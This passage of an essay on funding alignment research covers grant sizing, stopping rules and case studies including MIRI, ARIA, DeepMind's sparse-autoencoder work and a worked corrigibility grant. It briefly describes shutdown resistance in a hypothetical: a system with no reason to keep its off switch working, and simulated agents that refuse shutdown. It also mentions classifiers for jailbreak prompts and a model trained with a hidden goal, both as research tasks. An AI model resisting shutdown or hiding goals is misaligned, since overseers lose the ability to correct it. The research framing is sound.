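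The $1 million grant did much less. Among firms that had never won before, it roughly doubled citation-weighted patents, but the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Howell included previous winners. She found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages.

In 2012, the department spent $38 million on 257 first-phase grants and $112 million on 111 second-phase grants. Howell calculates that the second-phase money could have paid for about 750 more first-phase grants, increasing the programme's effect on patents by a factor of about 2.5. She doesn't recommend this, partly because firms might not apply for the first phase without the prospect of a second.

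The second-phase estimates are less reliable. There were too few applicants to compare firms near a cut-off, so Howell compared winners with losers. If officials picked the better firms, this method would make the grant look more effective than it was, so the weak results are more striking.

But many of the most promising firms never applied for the second phase. About 37% of first-phase winners didn't apply, and 19% of those had raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8% of the firms that did apply. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary by Howell, attributes this partly to rules that excluded firms that were mostly owned by investors or had changed their business strategy. The study therefore shows that $1 million did little for the firms that applied for it. The firms that raised venture capital instead may have made good use of the extra money.

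That limits how far the finding applies to alignment theory. An energy firm could use a small grant to show private investors that its technology worked, but a team that defines corrigibility has no such investors to turn to. A good theory team is therefore more likely to need a second grant. The best first-time grantees might still not reapply if AI companies hire them, so a funder should find out why strong grantees don't come back.

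Patents and revenue also leave out most of what an alignment funder wants, which is work that other people can use. Cohen (2026) reports evidence that the energy department's grants can stimulate complementary innovation at other firms. Santoleri notes that results from other grant programmes are also mixed.

The officials' rankings didn't predict how well firms would do, which may be the finding most relevant to alignment. Alignment reviewers seem to have similar trouble telling proposals apart. A funder whose reviewers have this trouble has good reason to make many small first grants, and to want more evidence than a reviewer's approval before making one of them seven times larger.

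### MIRI from 2016 to 2020

Open Philanthropy decided several times how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had focused on theoretical research into AI risk since 2013. In 2016, it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers and results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed parts of this work, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might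 produce in one to three years.

It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead, partly because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when hardly anyone else was working on it.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were almost no evidence of whether it had made progress, so they justified neither a lower opinion of the research nor a large increase in funding. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive, which suggests MIRI may have needed experienced guidance more than extra people. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy was right to make a modest grant and refuse the large one. MIRI (2016) still planned to double its research team, with help from other donors.

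One of the five results, logical induction, was new and had no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a stock market. Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. A reasoner who gives a statement a 50% chance must be willing to buy or sell its share for 50 cents.

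If a reasoner's probabilities are treated as market prices, the reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that an algorithm can achieve this. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading. Such a reasoner can learn to predict mathematical facts before it has proofs of them.

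In October 2017, sooner than it had expected, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) gives two main reasons. First, a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research overall.

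The review was evidence in the research's favor. If the reviewer was right 77% of the time, the review would raise the probability that the research was sound from 10% to 27%. At 62% accuracy, it would raise it only to 15%. The review would be weaker evidence if Open Philanthropy had shown the work to many researchers before finding an enthusiast.

But the review assessed the quality of one result, and a strong theorem about mathematical uncertainty doesn't show that such theorems will make AI safer. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had said that a renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit. The evidence in 2017 supported renewal, at least for a funder willing to pay for a small chance of a very large benefit, but it gave much less support for spending two and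 a half times as much a year.

The amount seems to have been based on how much MIRI could spend. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could use well, and the increase was conditional on MIRI raising the other half from other donors. This condition kept MIRI from depending on a single funder, but it didn't require any particular research progress.

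The same year, MIRI began a new set of research directions, which became its largest focus and which it mostly kept unpublished. Open Philanthropy had added money largely because of logical induction, but the grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend that money on a different line of research. General support has advantages, but a funder can still ask how much of an increase will go to the work that justified it.

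Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years in 2019, then $7.7 million over two years in 2020. MIRI (2020) put this, together with what remained of the 2019 grant, at $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget. According to both Open Philanthropy's record of the 2019 grant and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020), Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee's combined judgements set the amount.

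Open Philanthropy's annual support for MIRI had grown almost ninefold since 2016, and the only new research evidence it had cited for the increase was one review of logical induction. The committee may have known more about MIRI's unpublished work. In December 2019, though, MIRI said publicly that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. On the public evidence in early 2020, Open Philanthropy could defend renewing its support at the existing level, but not such a large increase.

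That December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

The announcement doesn't prove that the earlier grants were mistakes, because a grant can be worth making even if the research fails. It also wasn't a judgment on logical induction, which belonged to a different line of research. But because most of the newer work was unpublished, outsiders had little chance of noticing the problem first. A funder that greatly increases its support for unpublished research should have at least one independent person read it.

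### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, made a far larger commitment to Resolution, which announced the grant in July 2026. Resolution says it will receive a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring success and computing needs. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The full $160 million would be slightly more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants.

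The announced conditions concern Resolution's capacity to spend the money, not its research results, though the full agreement may include other terms. Such conditions make sense for a new organisation like Resolution, which had no results of its own to judge. A target for theorems could have pushed it towards easy ones. Hiring and computing needs are easier to check. If Resolution can't find enough good people, Coefficient can keep money that would otherwise sit idle or pay for weak hires.

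Resolution also argues that size itself will speed up the research. It plans to have the equivalent of 40–80 full-time staff within two years and to pursue several lines of research together, so that partial success in one can fill a gap in another. It argues that separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will manage very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. It also expects to need strong security to get access to the most advanced models, and a large organisation can spread that cost over many projects.

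A large portfolio can succeed even if most of its bets fail. Ten independent bets, each with a 20% chance of success, would give Resolution an 89% chance of at least one success. But the bets are not fully independent, because Resolution is relying on AI to speed up all of them and isn't confident that this will work in time. If every bet needed that speedup, and the chance of getting it in time was 50%, the overall chance would fall to 45%.

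The main objection to the conditions is that Resolution could meet them even if its research was going badly. It pays well above nonprofit norms and has well-known leaders, so it might have a 90% chance of meeting a hiring target if its approach is sound and an 80% chance if it isn't. Meeting the target would then raise a 20% estimate that the approach is sound to only 22%. An organisation can also use a lot of computing power without making any progress.

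A hiring condition may do harm if it encourages Resolution to lower its hiring standards, much as AstraZeneca's volume targets encouraged teams to advance weak drugs. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage for other new organisations. If most of its hires leave similar work elsewhere, it could meet the condition without adding much to the field.

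Resolution says it took six weeks to get from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. That is enough time to question a plan and check references, but not to see what the new organisation can do. Coefficient must have relied heavily on what it could learn about the founders and their earlier work. Speed is valuable if Resolution is right that superintelligence could arrive in the next few years, because a six-month investigation would use up a sixth of the time if only three years remain.

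Coefficient could have moved just as fast by confirming one year of funding and deciding on the rest later. But people might not have left secure jobs for a single year of salary, and Resolution would have had trouble planning for a staff of 40–80. These risks make the $108 million base easier to defend. The other $52 million pays for growth beyond the base, and there should be some research to look at by the time Resolution needs that money.

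Coefficient could therefore add a research review before it releases that money. 1% of the $52 million would buy $520,000 of experts' time, more than the whole corrigibility grant. If the reviewers had a 25% chance of finding good reason to withhold the money, the review would save $13 million on average.

The reviewers could start with the lines of research that Resolution has dropped. In such a risky portfolio, some lines should probably have failed by then. If Resolution has hired everyone it wanted but hasn't closed or shrunk any of them, Coefficient should find out why before it pays for more people.

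## When to stop, and why funders stop late

A funder may end a grant because the line of research looks unsound, because another use of the money looks better, or because the result will be reached without the grant. The grantee gets much the same letter in each case, so the reasons are easy to confuse. But they depend on different evidence, and the next funder should draw different conclusions from them.

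| Reason for ending | What should reverse the decision | What the next funder should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The line looks unsound | A finding that an unsound line would rarely produce | The idea is probably a bad bet |
| Something else is better | More money, or bad news about the alternative | Almost nothing about the idea |
| The result will arrive anyway | Slower progress elsewhere | The idea may be good, but it doesn't need a grant |

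At month eight, the foundation should pay the corrigibility team's second tranche of $200,000 if it thinks the line of research is at least 17% likely to be sound. At 20%, the tranche has an expected benefit of $240,000. If another team would produce $400,000 of expected benefit with the same money, and the foundation can fund only one team, it should fund the other team, even though it has learned nothing bad about the corrigibility research.

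If someone else would eventually prove the theorem, the foundation may be right to end the grant even when it is certain that the line of research is sound. Suppose the $1.2 million is the value of having the theorem for ten years, or $120,000 a year. If an AI company would prove the same theorem later, the grant buys only the years in between. A foundation certain of success should then pay the $200,000 only if the grant produces the theorem at least 20 months sooner. A foundation that is 71% confident would need the theorem 28 months sooner, and one that is 20% confident would need it more than eight years sooner.

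### ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of risky research, cancelled a large award because it expected much of the result to be achieved anyway. The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety for uses such as running critical infrastructure. In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning part of the system by the end of 2027. In an earlier phase, ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

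The call asked applicants to estimate what would happen without the grant, known as a counterfactual baseline. They had to propose metrics, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict how the scores would change over two years with both general improvements in AI and their own work. Forecasting slow general progress makes an applicant's own contribution look larger, so a funder should also make its own forecast.

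ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, programme director David Dalrymple said the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce would "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

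Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably select nobody, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the application deadline. When he mentioned his doubts, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Without that conversation, ARIA might have spent weeks reviewing proposals it didn't expect to fund.

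General AI progress can replace only part of what ARIA wanted to buy. The call also required strong security and an independent board whose only mission was to ensure the technology served humanity. Better models don't create such an organisation, and the interview contains no explanation of why ARIA no longer needed one. The case for cancelling is therefore stronger for the research than for the institution.

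ARIA continued the programme and broadened its work on tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. Dalrymple expects these tools to become more valuable as models get better at using them. The foundation could similarly divide the corrigibility grant, ending support for the proof while still funding the search for a definition.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, moved away from a method because the method had begun to look less promising and other projects looked better. This was a company lab changing its own research plan, not a funder ending a grant. The researchers could move to other projects, which probably made stopping easier.

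When a language model reads text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list by adding a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers hope that each pattern, called a latent, stands for a concept people would recognise. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, called the method effective for discovering such concepts. In April 2024, a Google DeepMind team listed scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

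Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, so the team couldn't check the latents directly. Instead, it chose a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safeguards), and then tested them on different prompts with new jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it had less room to learn accidental patterns.

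A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one autoencoder latent couldn't even fit the training data, and one that used about 20 could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had similarly disappointing results using sparse autoencoders for different kinds of probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Smith and colleagues argued that if the method were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where it beat simpler methods.

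Suppose the team had initially put the chance that sparse autoencoders would transform the field at 50%, and that a transformative method would lose this kind of comparison 40% of the time and an ordinary one 80% of the time. One loss would lower the team's estimate to 33%, and four independent losses would lower it to 6%. But the actual losses weren't fully independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reported one of them, and two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind study.

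Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had been useful, for example, for finding accidental patterns in the team's own data. The team also said it would return to the research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the method's main problems. A funder ending a grant could usefully record what would lead it to fund the work again, so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole argument when it receives a later application.

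Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) concludes that the interpretability team should have tested autoencoders on practical tasks sooner. In 2024, the team mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be for the method to be useful.

The team now uses proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet study directly. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. For open-ended work, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. It then looks for a proxy task that could confirm what it has found, and moves on if it can't find one.

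Two weeks is far too short to expect a theorem, since at λ = 0.5 a sound line of research has about a 2% chance of producing a result in that time. But the rule requires only a way to test the idea, which a theorist might find within a few months. If a conceptual team can't say after eight months what would test its idea, that is a better reason for the foundation to stop than the lack of a theorem.

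A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this kind of planning steers people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The objection is stronger against asking researchers to predict the benefits of their work than against asking for a test, because people could check consequences of Darwin's theory long before anyone knew how it would be useful.

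### How often ARPA-E ends projects

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, has some of the best data on how a public funder manages projects after the first payment. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reviewed data from the agency's first six years, when the average award was $2.3 million. Every quarter, programme directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major ones and might not recover.

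The agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. On average, it lengthened projects by half a year and increased their budgets by $0.2 million. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. If a team missed a milestone that was too ambitious, the programme director might change the target, move the date or drop the milestone.

ARPA-E may have been right to stop only 6% of its projects, because many of the others may have deserved their full term. But a funder that rarely ends projects gains little from the right to do so. If the foundation ended only 6% of grants like the corrigibility grant at month eight, it would save an average of $12,000 per grant, compared with $160,000 if it could identify and end every unsound one.

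The ratings also show why a mechanical stopping rule could go wrong. The table gives the chance of each rating in the next quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next | Yellow next | Green next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If these odds also applied to projects with two red ratings in a row, and ARPA-E had ended all of those projects, about a third of them would otherwise have received a better rating by the next quarter. Some projects with consecutive red ratings did recover and run to full term. But a better rating doesn't always mean better research, since programme directors could also change the milestones.

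Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analysed ARPA-E's data for the National Academies, published a fuller study in 2020. *Know when to fold 'em* found that staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Such a response could be giving a late project more time, so the finding doesn't show that staff usually cut struggling projects.

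Projects whose budget or timeline the agency had cut were less likely to produce early research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Staff may have correctly picked the weaker projects, but the cuts may also have reduced output, since a team that planned for three years and gets two may have to abandon work halfway. Goldstein and Kearney see active management as a way to reduce risk across a portfolio, which is plausible, but nobody knows what these projects would have achieved with their full funding.

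### Why funders stop late

Venture capital firms lose money when they stop too late, so they have more reason than a foundation to stop on time. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied US venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004. The more rounds of funding a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, even though expected returns fell from one round to the next.

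Guler's explanation is largely political. People inside a firm, its co-investors and its backers may all protect an investment for reasons unrelated to its returns. She suggests that procedures designed to correct individual bias can make this worse, because they involve more people with something to protect. A foundation that adds a committee to its renewal process could have the same problem. If three funders support the corrigibility team, the first to withdraw may cause the team to collapse and annoy the other two.

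Investors' own accounts also mention reputation and sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), by a venture capitalist, admits that most of the investments the firm made to protect earlier ones were "marginal or outright bad". The author had learned about sunk costs at business school but still had to learn the lesson from experience. Venture capital, the post adds, is a small world where reputation matters as well as the merits of each new investment, and alignment funding is a much smaller world.

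Stopping late is not always a mistake, though, because the remaining cost shrinks as a project nears its end, so continuing can make sense at a lower chance of success. In the simple version of the corrigibility grant, where a sound line always delivers by month 24, the minimum chance of success that justifies continuing falls from 17% at month eight to 8% at month 16 and 2% at month 22. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) calls this kind of continuation because of sunk costs "rational escalation".

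If the team has no theorem at month 24 and asks for another eight months, the extension costs $100,000 and the bar again looks like 8%. The foundation could keep granting extensions for years on this calculation. But at λ = 0.5, even a sound line has only a 28% chance of producing the theorem in any eight-month period, so the true bar for paying the full $100,000 is about 29%. The foundation should never assume the next extension will be the last just because the team plans it that way.

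Evidence of failure is also harder to interpret than evidence of success. A companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007), found that investors' experience and distance from a company helped explain how they handled unsuccessful companies, but not successful ones. *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, also by Guler, reports that firms with more investment experience and fewer spare resources seemed better at ending failing investments, and that this ability predicted their long-run performance. A new alignment funder with a lot of money has the opposite profile, so it may be worse at ending failing grants.

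Drug companies also have trouble stopping on time. *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2004) quotes a Novartis executive as saying "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". It puts the cost of keeping a drug in trials at about $30,000 a day, or $11 million for the extra year.

*Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) argues that the main obstacles are people's behaviour and companies' culture and organisation, not science. It recommends rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes, and dropping targets for moving projects forward unless they also take quality into account. AstraZeneca's volume targets show why. The paper also suggests presenting the end of a project as a gain for whatever the company can fund next. A programme officer who ends the corrigibility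 grant could tell colleagues which team will get the $200,000.

Small organisations may find stopping even harder. *Schrödinger's pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation* (McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues, 2020) points out that large drug companies outsourced research partly because they expected smaller firms to be better at ending failing projects. But a firm with only one drug has nothing else to work on if it stops. The corrigibility team has the same problem, and a fund that supports only corrigibility research has it to almost the same degree.

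*终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* ("Why is it so hard to end new drug projects?"), a Chinese-language response to Peck and colleagues reposted by ipsvirus (2015), argues that ending projects quickly would have stopped the development of some of the most successful drugs in history. According to the response, statins failed in their first animal model and Prozac failed its first phase II trial. It also questions whether experts can tell good projects from bad ones unless the difference is very large.

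These examples show that an early failure shouldn't automatically end a project. But before deciding how patient to be, a funder also needs to know how many other drugs failed early, continued and never worked, which the examples don't tell us. The point about experts is stronger, given how often alignment reviewers disagree.

Organisations can also stop too early. *Perspectives on program mis-implementation among U.S. local public health departments* asked 350 people why their departments had ended programmes that should have continued, and 86% said grant funding had run out. When asked why departments had continued programmes that should have ended, 56% cited sustained funding. Both answers suggest programmes often last as long as their money, whatever their merits. A grant ends by itself unless somebody renews it, whereas a venture capital firm may need to act to stop a failing investment.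 Foundations may therefore be slow to end grants early and still let good ones lapse.

### When a project can change its goals

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) describes the "impossibility of proving failure", a problem that would remain even if nobody had a bias or a reputation to protect. A project can prove that it has succeeded by reaching its goal, but missing the goal shows only that this team didn't reach it with this much time and money. The project might still succeed with another year, a different method, or a different use for what the team has found.

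Adner and Levinthal argue that treating an investment as a real option makes sense only when people can say in advance what would count as failure. When the people running a project can keep changing its methods and goals, they can always find another reason to continue. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

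They also distinguish between holding an option and being one. An executive with 20 projects can lose one without much harm. The people working on that project may see their careers damaged if it ends, and they may not know what else the company could do with the money. They mostly fear that a good project will be ended, while the executive also has to worry about bad projects using up money.

Conceptual research is an extreme case, because researchers can change the question as easily as the method. Suppose the corrigibility team's definition fails in month eight. The team weakens the definition. When the weaker version fails too, the team restricts it to systems that can't copy themselves, and later turns to a related property that looks easier to define. Each step may be sensible, but after two years no observation could show that "the project" has failed.

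Under the formula for silence with λ = 0.5, eight months without a result should lower the foundation's belief from 20% to 15%. If the foundation then resets its belief to 20% for each new question, it will never fall below 15%. If all the questions depend on the same central idea, the months without a result should add up, and the belief should be 8% after two years. Most changes of question fall between these two cases. The foundation should ask which of the old assumptions the new question still needs, and carry over the evidence against those.

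*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow) objects that fixed stopping rules ignore learning, since a rule written at the start reflects what people knew then and the point of the work is to know more. It argues that flexible projects have value because they create new choices, such as changing a project's scale or use, and that ending the project is only one of them. Setting criteria in advance is not the only way to make stopping easier.

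Conceptual research can benefit from a change of plan. John Wentworth proved his Telephone Theorem after returning to an idea he had dropped as a dead end, and ARC made progress on its estimates after adopting a new goal. A funder who had held either to their first plan would have paid for worse research. ARIA's call even encouraged applicants to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

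Adner and Levinthal accept that rigid rules waste discoveries. In their reply to critics, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), they complain that the critics treat the problem as one of implementation and so ignore a trade-off. The more freedom a project has to follow what it finds, the harder it is to end on time.

They are right about the trade-off, but a grant can reduce it by fixing the money and the date while leaving the question open. The corrigibility team could change its definition as often as it liked until month eight. After that, to pursue a new question, the team would have to compete with outside applicants for the second tranche, with credit for what it had learned. The foundation should fund the new question if it would do so on those terms, but not if the best argument is that the team has already spent eight months on related work.

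A team may still find something promising in month seven and have no time to turn it into a proposal. The foundation could offer a short bridging payment to cover writing one. It should give each team only one such payment, because a team that can always get another has no deadline.

### Ending a grant well

The foundation should first decide how much notice to give. If it reviews the corrigibility grant in month eight, when the first tranche runs out, a negative decision leaves two people without pay the same week. It could instead review the grant in month six and pay the team until month eight whatever it decides. If the team has no results, the foundation's belief would be 16% in month six instead of 15% in month eight, so reviewing early would lose very little evidence. The loss is larger for fast empirical work, where two more months without results would lower the belief from 8% to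 6%.

A tie-off grant gives people more time, but promising one can make a foundation slower to stop. Suppose it promises the team $50,000 if it ends the grant at month eight, and nothing if the grant runs its full term. Ending the grant then saves only $150,000, so the bar for continuing falls from 17% to 12.5%. A team at 15%, which would otherwise lose its grant, would keep it. The foundation can avoid this by setting aside the $50,000 at the start and paying it whenever its support ends, whether at month eight or month 24.

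AI safety funders take roughly two to five months to decide on applications, so four months' funding gives the team only enough time to apply to one or two of them. If the money is flexible, one researcher can write up the failed definitions while the other looks for a job.

Writing up failures can be worth the money even if nobody continues the research. If another team would otherwise spend $100,000 on the same definitions, a month-long write-up costing $12,500 pays for itself if it has at least a one in eight chance of preventing that. Smith and colleagues published their results as informal notes because they didn't think the material suited a paper, but the notes were still detailed enough for others to learn from. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls a rigorous negative result "still an important contribution", though the researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to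 succeed.

The foundation should also publish its own reason for stopping, if the team agrees, and say just as clearly whether it was satisfied with the team. *Establishing an environment in which rigorous scientific inquiry is practiced*, by a former leader of drug research, describes congratulating teams that worked well on drugs that failed, while dealing firmly with sloppy science. If the corrigibility team did careful work on an idea that failed, the foundation could say so in a reference.

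Applicants can do a lot of unpaid work for a competition that is then cancelled. ARIA asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages and evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the applicant won. Ideally, applicants would also show that future staff had agreed to join. ARIA had paid some teams to prepare, but it let anyone apply. A funder that might cancel an award because AI is improving quickly should decide whether to do so before asking for this much unpaid work, or offer to pay for some of it.

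Independent researchers lose the most when a grant ends. Google DeepMind's researchers could put sparse autoencoders aside and start on something else with the same employer. The corrigibility team would lose its salaries, and perhaps its working partnership, on the day its grant ended. A four-month search for new work would cost the two researchers up to $50,000 between them.

That is a reason to pay for the transition, but not to keep funding research that the foundation no longer believes in. Another sixteen months on a failed definition would cost the foundation $200,000, four times as much as the tie-off grant. The researchers would still have to look for work afterward, and they would have to explain two years on a failed idea instead of eight months.

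## A milestone schedule for one conceptual grant, worked through

Suppose the foundation starts the corrigibility grant on 1 January 2027 and settles the whole schedule before the first payment. The schedule is an illustration, not any funder's policy, and a real foundation would set its own percentages.

As before, the team costs $150,000 a year, its line of research has a 20% chance of being sound, λ is 0.5 and the first result is worth $1.2 million. A result now counts only once somebody outside the team has used it in their own work. The foundation expects the first such result to lead to four more productive years, each yielding $600,000 of results for $150,000. Net of cost, those years add $1.8 million, so a first success is worth $3 million in total.

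On these numbers, the foundation should pay for another month as long as it thinks the line of research is at least 10% likely to be sound. It needs to think the chance is about 14% before committing to another 18 months, because it can't stop halfway, even though its confidence will keep falling if no results arrive.

### When to hold the first gate

| First gate | Belief if there is no result | Sound lines with a result by then | Spent by then |
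|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 16% | 22% | $75,000 |
| Month 18 | 11% | 53% | $225,000 |
| Month 36 | 5% | 78% | $450,000 |

A gate at month six would almost never change the decision. By then, perhaps 30% of sound lines and 20% of unsound ones would have explained why a definition fails, and perhaps 10% of sound lines and 1% of unsound ones would have had a prediction confirmed. If a team had done neither, the chance that its line was sound would still be 13%, and the foundation needs only 12% to justify paying until month 18. The team would spend weeks on a report that couldn't end the grant, and might spend the preceding months on work chosen to look good in it.

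A gate at month 36 is too late. If there is no result, the belief falls to 10% after about 19 months. If the foundation keeps paying until month 36, it spends about $201,000 more for an expected benefit of about $149,000.

At month 18, a silent line is close enough to the bar that whether to end it depends on other evidence. A foundation would gain $60,000 on average by committing to 36 months at the start, $105,000 by ending every silent grant at month 18, and $174,000 by using the milestones below to choose which silent grants to end. The gate is therefore worth up to $69,000. Eighteen months is also close to the soft deadline of about 17 months that Green and Taylor's equations gave for a similar project.

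The $300,000 divides into $225,000 for the first 18 months, $50,000 set aside for a tie-off grant, and $25,000 for judges and computing. The foundation pays the salaries every month whatever the team reports, and the milestones affect only whether there is a second term. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) gives a reason to keep pay separate from reports. In Li's model, a researcher may privately learn that a project is promising, and will hide this if reporting it would lower their pay. An optimal contract ties pay to success and time, not to reported findings. Li compares this to NIH, which generally sets each year's amount when it makes an award and uses progress reports to decide whether to continue. Li's contract also includes bonuses for success, which a salary grant doesn't have.

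### Wording the milestones

*IGNITE Milestone Examples*, from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), asks for a goal, a date and quantitative evidence that the researchers have reached the goal. The institute's *CounterACT Cooperative Agreements Examples* adds that a milestone should be a study's outcome, such as toxicology results with no adverse events at five times the therapeutic dose, rather than the study's completion. The National Cancer Institute calls quantitative milestones the gold standard but accepts qualitative ones in some cases.

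A definition of corrigibility has no dose to measure. The foundation can still ask for an outcome that a judge can answer yes or no, and can put numbers on how often an unsound line would pass. The grant letter might contain these four items:

1. By 31 May 2028, the team shows that at least one of its definitions A, B and C fails, and gives a general reason. A logician named in the letter writes two variants of the failed definition and checks whether the reason settles them too.
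2. By 31 December 2027, the team registers one prediction that follows from its best surviving definition. A control theorist named in the letter, who has no ties to the team, tests it by 31 May 2028.
3. In May 2028, the foundation gives a current AI model the team's original proposal, one week and $5,000 of computing. The team meets the milestone if the model produces nothing as good as the team's best result.
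4. If by 31 December 2029 the team has neither a confirmed prediction nor a result that an outsider has used, the foundation ends the grant.

The table gives the assumed probabilities. Those for the first three milestones apply to lines with no result by month 18, so the belief starts at 11%. For the kill criterion, the belief starts at the original 20%.

| Event | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
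|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team finds a general reason | 80% | 40% | 19% | 4% |
| Judge confirms the prediction | 50% | 5% | 54% | 6% |
| AI model fails to match the result | 70% | 40% | 17% | 6% |
| Kill criterion applies | 11% | 95% | 3% | 82% |

Suppose definition B, the one that fails, describes a system indifferent to whether its operators shut it down. The team might find that such a system has no reason to keep its off switch working when it rewrites its own code. Most competent teams could find a counterexample to one wording in 18 months. An explanation of the failure that also covers the logician's variants is harder to find, and it lets everybody see which repairs won't work.

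The team might predict that simulated agents built to satisfy definition C will accept shutdown in at least 18 of 20 runs, even after rewriting their planning code, while agents built to satisfy definition B will refuse in at least half. The judge chooses the simulated environment after the team registers the prediction, so the team can't tune its agents to the environment.

The letter allows only one prediction because testing repeatedly until the desired result appears produces false positives, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns about experiments generally. If a team pursuing an unsound line of research had a 5% chance of getting each prediction right and registered ten, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one right.

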